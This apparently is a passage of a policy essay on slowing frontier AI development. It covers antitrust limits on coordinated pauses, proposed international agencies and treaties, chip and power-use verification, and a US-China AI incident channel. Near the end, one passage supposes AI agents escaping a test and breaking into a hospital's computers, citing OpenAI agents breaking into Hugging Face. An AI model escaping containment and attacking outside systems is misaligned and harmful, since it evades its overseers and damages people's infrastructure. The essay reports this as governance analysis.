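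The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing jailbreaks, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do, leaves each company free to release what it wants. Agreeing on a common safety test is riskier, particularly if it keeps smaller competitors out. A joint promise to release nothing for six months is riskier still, because it directly restricts what customers can buy. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic has suggested.

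Companies can lawfully slow down on their own, even if several do it at about the same time. It is less clear whether a company can lawfully announce that it will pause if its rivals do. The announcement may be inviting them to make an agreement, and the FTC has brought cases over invitations to collude that nobody accepted.

The proposed solutions give the government different roles. A Lawfare article suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC could announce in guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, and that Congress could create safe harbors. In December 2024, the agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Alaga and Schuett suggest passing information through a third party, such as a shared auditor, so that the companies don't have to deal with one another directly.

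Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted by Mowshowitz, proposes using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The agreement he proposes would cover shared safety practices, outside evaluations and a procedure for coordinated delays. Companies wouldn't need such an agreement to slow down together if a law required them all to do so.

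Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). They propose a structure for safety talks that could start before the US government acts, which implies that companies don't need the exemption to begin. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also said publicly that the company didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

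There is good reason to be suspicious when AI companies agree to delay new models, because they could profit from the delay even if it did nothing for safety. Suppose the leading companies together sell $10 billion of AI services every three months, and a new generation of models would force them to cut prices by 20 percent. If they all delayed it by three months and sold the same amount in that time, their customers would pay them $2 billion more than they would have without the delay.

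A company can start safety talks or slow down alone, but whether it can legally agree with rivals to limit the pace of development is a separate question. Of these options, such an agreement could gain the most time, but it also most resembles a cartel. An antitrust exemption could cover only delays that a government agency had approved, for a fixed period, while leaving agreements on prices and customers illegal.

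### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting him design the rules. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and Karpf argues that all his proposals benefit the company and that it can revise them when they get in its way. Karpf wants the government to regulate the industry and hold it liable for harm. He thinks outside monitors that lack government power end up serving the companies they watch.

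In his November essay, Amodei answers part of Karpf's criticism. He would give a government agency the power to block models, keep companies liable for harm and let states pass stricter laws. He also proposes a waiting period at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted, so he isn't only asking for rules the company already follows. But the difference also supports Karpf, because it shows how much less Anthropic will do voluntarily. Legislators could use the proposal as a starting point and let the company's critics help set the numbers.

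The technology investor David Sacks also objected in September that slowing down would let China catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

Since then, Anthropic has partly met the dare with its six-week delay and 14-day wait. A much longer slowdown by one company would gain no more time than its lead over the next company, unless others slowed down too. Some researchers think they would. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the companies aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, because the danger is now so great that one company stopping would make it easier for others to stop. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. In August, Mowshowitz wasn't yet convinced that stopping alone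 was right, but said he had become much less sure.

Amodei largely accepts the point about China. He wrote in September that pacing by democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have", and that going further would create a serious national security risk. He also supports export controls on chips, which could prolong that lead. With a nine-month lead, the US could delay for 60 days and stay ahead, but it could not stay ahead through the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks safety requires unless China slowed down too.

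## An international agency and a treaty with verification

A long slowdown in AI development would require an agreement between the US and China. No court could enforce it, and neither government would take the other's word that its companies were complying. Researchers have therefore proposed international agencies that would write common rules, and treaties that would let countries check each other's compliance.

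Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, group the possible institutions into four models:

- **A Commission on Frontier AI** would bring experts together to assess AI's benefits and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
- **An Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. The UN's aviation agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do similar work.
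- **A Frontier AI Collaborative** would develop or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it, much as the Gavi alliance does with vaccines.
- **An AI Safety Project** would give leading researchers the models and computing power to work on safety together, as CERN gives physicists a shared laboratory.

Only the governance organization would hold anyone to a rule, but the others could help it. If a commission convinced governments that racing endangered them too, their prisoner's dilemma could become a stag hunt, in which each does best by cooperating as long as the others do. The collaborative could reserve its technology for countries that accept the rules. Ho and colleagues warn that international standards take a long time to write, and that governments may refuse to join a high-stakes treaty if they fear that others will secretly cheat. Three other designs, which are more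 detailed, address these problems differently.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To earn a certificate, a country might have to license training runs above a certain size (such as 10²⁴ computing operations), the companies that carry them out, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

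National regulators would inspect the companies. The organization would check that each country's laws met the standard and that its regulators enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

A hypothetical country sells $28 billion of AI products a year to certified countries and could gain $5 billion a year by letting its companies break the rules. If caught, it would lose its certificate and those sales, so it does better to keep the rules if it thinks the chance of getting caught is more than 18 percent.

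Sanctions often fail because each country would rather let others bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would lose its own certificate. They admit that if a key market left, others might follow.

Foreign inspectors would not need to enter companies, which would protect trade secrets and make joining easier. But the US would then have to trust Chinese regulators to inspect Chinese companies, and vice versa. The proposal also leaves out military AI. A government that expected AI to give it a decisive military advantage might accept the loss of trade.

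### Halting a model that fails its tests

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty for civilian and military AI. Government safety institutes would test every model above a computing threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its internal workings. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, the treaty's members would have to ensure that development paused. Because the pause is conditional, governments that disagree about the danger could all sign, as with companies' if-then commitments.

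The institutes would set the computing threshold and revise it over time. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review differ by a factor of up to 10,000, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

Deciding when a risk is unacceptable would be even harder. For security reasons, an institute might be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, and other countries would have to accept its results. If an American institute approved a model that a Chinese institute would have stopped, China would have no test of its own to cite. The treaty includes no penalty for a country that lets a dangerous model continue. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and a share of AI's benefits are the most promising incentives to join.

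### Banning large training runs

The most restrictive of the three designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the size at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, but the ban might last for decades.

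The US and China would lead the coalition through an executive council and try to bring in every other country. Anyone whose AI chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep those chips in a monitored facility. A country that defied the ban would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could use other means to disrupt its project.

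Limiting the size of training runs would not be enough for long, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²², close to the level that needs no approval. Scher and colleagues therefore propose also restricting research on more capable general AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programs to help with enforcement.

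They acknowledge that the agreement would give up some of AI's benefits, end the US lead and risk leaking secrets. The agreement also focuses on training because they assume nobody has yet built an AI that can do much of the work of AI research. Once such a model exists, they write, a treaty would also have to control how people use models, which would require more invasive checks. A year later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, so a treaty negotiated now might need those controls from the start.

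| | Country certification | Conditional treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country, perhaps starting with a small group | Must include the US and China | Led by the US and China, open to all |
| Trigger | A country's laws or enforcement fall below the standard | Safety institutes find a model's risk unacceptable | Training above 10²⁴ operations, or banned research |
| Inspection | The organization checks countries, which check companies | Institutes test models; auditors check companies | Inspectors in data centers, plus national intelligence |
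| Penalty | Loss of access to markets and chips | None listed | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Incentive to join | Trade | Trade and a share of AI's benefits | Safety from superintelligence, and access to AI for permitted uses |
| Who changes the rule | The organization, with national regulators | The safety institutes | The executive council |

### Checking what the chips are doing

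All three designs depend on knowing who is training large models. Verification starts with chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that chip owners are using their chips as they declared, and that nobody is running a large undeclared project.

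New chips are relatively easy to find because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory that goes with them. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and follow them to a data center. Older chips, however, are already scattered around the world. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings, although it was looking just for large facilities.

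The operator of each data center would then declare what its chips had been used for, such as answering customers' questions or training a small model. The operator could also hand over a digital fingerprint of the records, which would reveal any later change to them without showing their contents.

Checking the declaration is much harder. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure no chips are removed. But a camera can't show what a chip is computing. A data center with 10,000 H100s, working at 40 percent of their top speed, performs about 10²⁵ operations a month. It could complete a run that exceeded MIRI's limit in about three days. Spread over a year, the same run would use only 0.8 percent of the data center's capacity.

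Inspectors can check declared training by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of its model during training. Inspectors pick two consecutive copies, run the declared training steps on the first and see whether they get the second. If a developer had invented 5 percent of its record, repeating 60 randomly chosen parts would expose it about 95 percent of the time. This confirms that the declared training took place, but not whether the chips also did undeclared work. To rule that out, inspectors also have to estimate the chips' total activity, for instance from their power use, and compare it with the declared total.

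Tools for measuring total activity are still at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, but a treaty would need sensors that work across thousands of chips whose owner might be trying to fool them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would record all data entering and leaving a group of chips in a way that both sides could trust.

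Other technical methods are no closer to being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model among the methods that need more research. It also covers a tamper-proof processor that would sit beside the AI chips and record what they do, and cites an estimate that making one secure enough could take several years.

Governments can already use verification methods that rely on people, such as interviewing staff, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues caution that nobody knows how well these methods would work, because success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues also expect that determined governments could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

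As a crude fallback, inspectors who can't tell what the chips in a known data center are doing can insist that the owner turn them off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider known data centers manageable, and hidden ones the most likely point of failure as violations require less computing power.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

A developer has good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from its models, code and data. The two sides could build a small neutral computing cluster that both had examined, repeat the training steps there, and release only the verdict. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the equipment.

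Cryptography could in principle remove the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could prove that it had stayed under the limit while keeping its model secret. Such proofs are still far too slow for large training runs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares them with secure areas built into chips, which are fast but require users to trust the manufacturer. That is a serious drawback for a treaty between the US and China, because an American company, Nvidia, designs many of the chips.

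### How someone might notice a hidden cluster

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that an American company would need about 20,000 H100s running constantly for two years to secretly train a model with 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. The chips would cost more than $600 million at 2025 prices, so the purchase itself could attract attention.

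The chips and their cooling would draw about 32 megawatts, the same amount of power as 26,000 American homes. Satellites can usually spot data centers above 10 megawatts, largely by their cooling equipment. The company could hide its chips inside a factory that itself used at least five times as much power, but only about fifty industrial sites in the US are big enough, and inspectors could visit all of them.

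The company might do better to split the chips among 1,250 sites with 16 chips each. Each site would train its own copy of the model and occasionally exchange updates with the others. This would make training less efficient and limit the model's size, but each site would draw only about 26 kilowatts.

Even 26 kilowatts is about 20 times what a typical American home uses, so the company would need commercial buildings. Most businesses use much less power at night, while AI chips run around the clock. In one set of measurements, fewer than 1 percent of buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts had such a steady load. Utilities could give inspectors a list of the buildings that do.

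Parshall cites a precedent in Canada, where the utility BC Hydro found illegal cannabis farms by comparing the electricity it sent out with what customers' meters recorded. He estimates that each farm drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility reduced electricity theft by more than 80 percent. But those growers were stealing power. A company that paid its bills would leave no gap between the electricity sent out and the electricity metered, so inspectors would have to rely on its unusual pattern of use.

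A small site inside a larger business would be harder to find, because the business's power use would disguise it. Inspectors would then have to visit buildings at random. If 200,000 buildings were large enough to hide a site and 1,250 of them did, about 480 visits would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 100 did, inspectors would need about 6,000 visits for the same chance. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios, the number of inspections would be comparable to the roughly 30,000 a year that the US workplace safety agency carries out.

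These estimates are for a private company using the public grid. A government running a secret project could falsify the grid's records or build a separate power plant, and Parshall doesn't analyze off-grid power. Foreign intelligence agencies would then have to find the project without the host country's help.

### Would secret cheating pay?

The most obvious objection to any such treaty is that countries could cheat in secret. A country that kept the rules while its rival broke them could fall permanently behind, so even a small chance of undetected cheating might keep it from signing.

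Defenders of verification can reply that inspectors only need to find a secret project before it succeeds. If they have a 10 percent chance of discovering it each month, a two-year project has an 8 percent chance of staying hidden throughout, compared with 53 percent for a six-month project. Better algorithms shorten the time a cheat needs, so a treaty that works when countries sign it could fail a few years later.

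Discovering a violation also has to lead to a penalty. Losing access to markets could deter most countries, but the US and China might each gamble that the other would not risk a deeper conflict over evidence it couldn't fully share. As in the repeated game at the start, the strongest penalty either country has may be to end the agreement and start racing again.

### Is AI like nuclear material?

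People who want an international AI agency often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from power plants and laboratories to weapons. Some parts of the inspectors' work would apply to AI better than others.

| What helps nuclear inspectors | Is there a counterpart in AI? |
|---|---|
| Few plants can make weapons-grade material | Yes, because few companies can make advanced chips |
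| Nuclear work leaves radioactive traces | Partly, because chips use a lot of power, but so do other machines |
| Inspectors can measure whether uranium is suitable for a bomb | No, because the same chips can serve customers or train a banned model |
| A bomb needs a fairly stable amount of material | No, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed |
| Nobody can copy plutonium | Only for chips, because a thief can copy a finished model |

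The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and that figure has stayed useful for decades. An AI agency would have to keep revising its equivalent. It would also have to monitor how chips are used every day, since a data center could switch from harmless work to a banned training run overnight without moving any equipment.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept full inspections, while the five recognized nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open. An AI treaty would instead have to apply its strictest rules to the countries leading in AI. The 1987 treaty in which the US and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent, because each side let the other station inspectors at the gates of one of its missile plants.

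The IAEA can't punish anyone. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the US and China both have a veto. If an AI agency worked the same way, either country could block action against itself.

The history of nuclear inspections also supports Koopmanschap and Barten's worry about hidden sites. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons program while inspectors regularly visited the facilities it had declared. Governments later gave the IAEA broader powers to look for undeclared work.

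### Who would be in charge?

Verification could give a few governments enormous power. Under MIRI's draft, the US and China would initially run the executive council, and the coalition's authorities would decide which medium-sized training runs could go ahead, so they could approve their own projects and block everyone else's. Technology that lets an agency disable chips remotely would also be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

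Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. That comparison will persuade only those who think someone is likely to build a controllable superintelligence soon. Baker and colleagues offer more practical safeguards, such as limiting verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The first safeguard conflicts with MIRI's 16-chip limit, because a regime would struggle to protect small users' privacy while searching for very small hidden clusters.

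Poorer countries complain instead that they could bear the costs of rules they had little part in writing. Under certification, a software company in a country without an AI regulator could lose its export markets even if it had built its product on a certified American model. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization they propose could monitor companies for countries that can't afford to, and that countries without frontier developers should have seats on its board.

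A shared AI program like Ho and colleagues' collaborative could give poorer countries something in return. But Ho and colleagues warn that access to a model may not help much in places that lack the education, infrastructure and local businesses to use it. Sharing the most capable general models would also spread the dangers the treaty was meant to contain.

### What governments have built so far

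No government has yet joined a treaty that limits the size of AI training runs. The first legally binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The network of government testing institutes works on common methods but has no power to inspect a country.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member country. The panel, which resembles the commission Ho and colleagues proposed, summarizes existing research each year without telling governments what to do. It can help governments agree on how dangerous AI is, but it can't enter a data center or find out whether a company has hidden a training run. The dialogue gives poorer countries a voice, but it can't verify anything either.

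The AI panel may find even its scientific work difficult. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews objections to copying the IPCC. The IPCC was set up after almost two decades of international assessments, and climate scientists have plentiful data, whereas AI researchers often depend on companies to share theirs.

The US and China have taken a small step toward cooperation on AI incidents. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The system would cover incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the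 two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

China confirmed the plan the next day. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments scheduled another round of talks for no later than November. The sentences about the channel don't define an incident or require either side to report one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

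The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, US officials could explain that it was an accident and identify the computers the attack was coming from. China could check the addresses and see whether the attack stopped. But it couldn't verify the US account of the cause, or learn about incidents the US chose not to report. Bessent's proposal also excluded chip export controls from the discussion, although any treaty that relies on tracking chips would have to address who may buy them.

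### Can negotiators move fast enough?

Governments spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and their attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001. If an AI treaty took as long to negotiate, its limits on computing could become useless long before it was finished.

A crisis can speed up international agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests soon afterward. Baker and colleagues think an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could have a similar effect. But governments would still need working verification tools, some of which require years of research, and they would have to fund that research before knowing whether they would ever sign a treaty.

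Negotiators could also start small. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of their organization within six months of a summit and settle the detailed standards later. Scher and colleagues propose beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to a ban. In 2023, Trager and colleagues recommended exploring a registry of who owns AI chips. This would be a sensible early step because countries could build the registry before agreeing on any limit, and recording chips at the factory would leave inspectors fewer to search for later.
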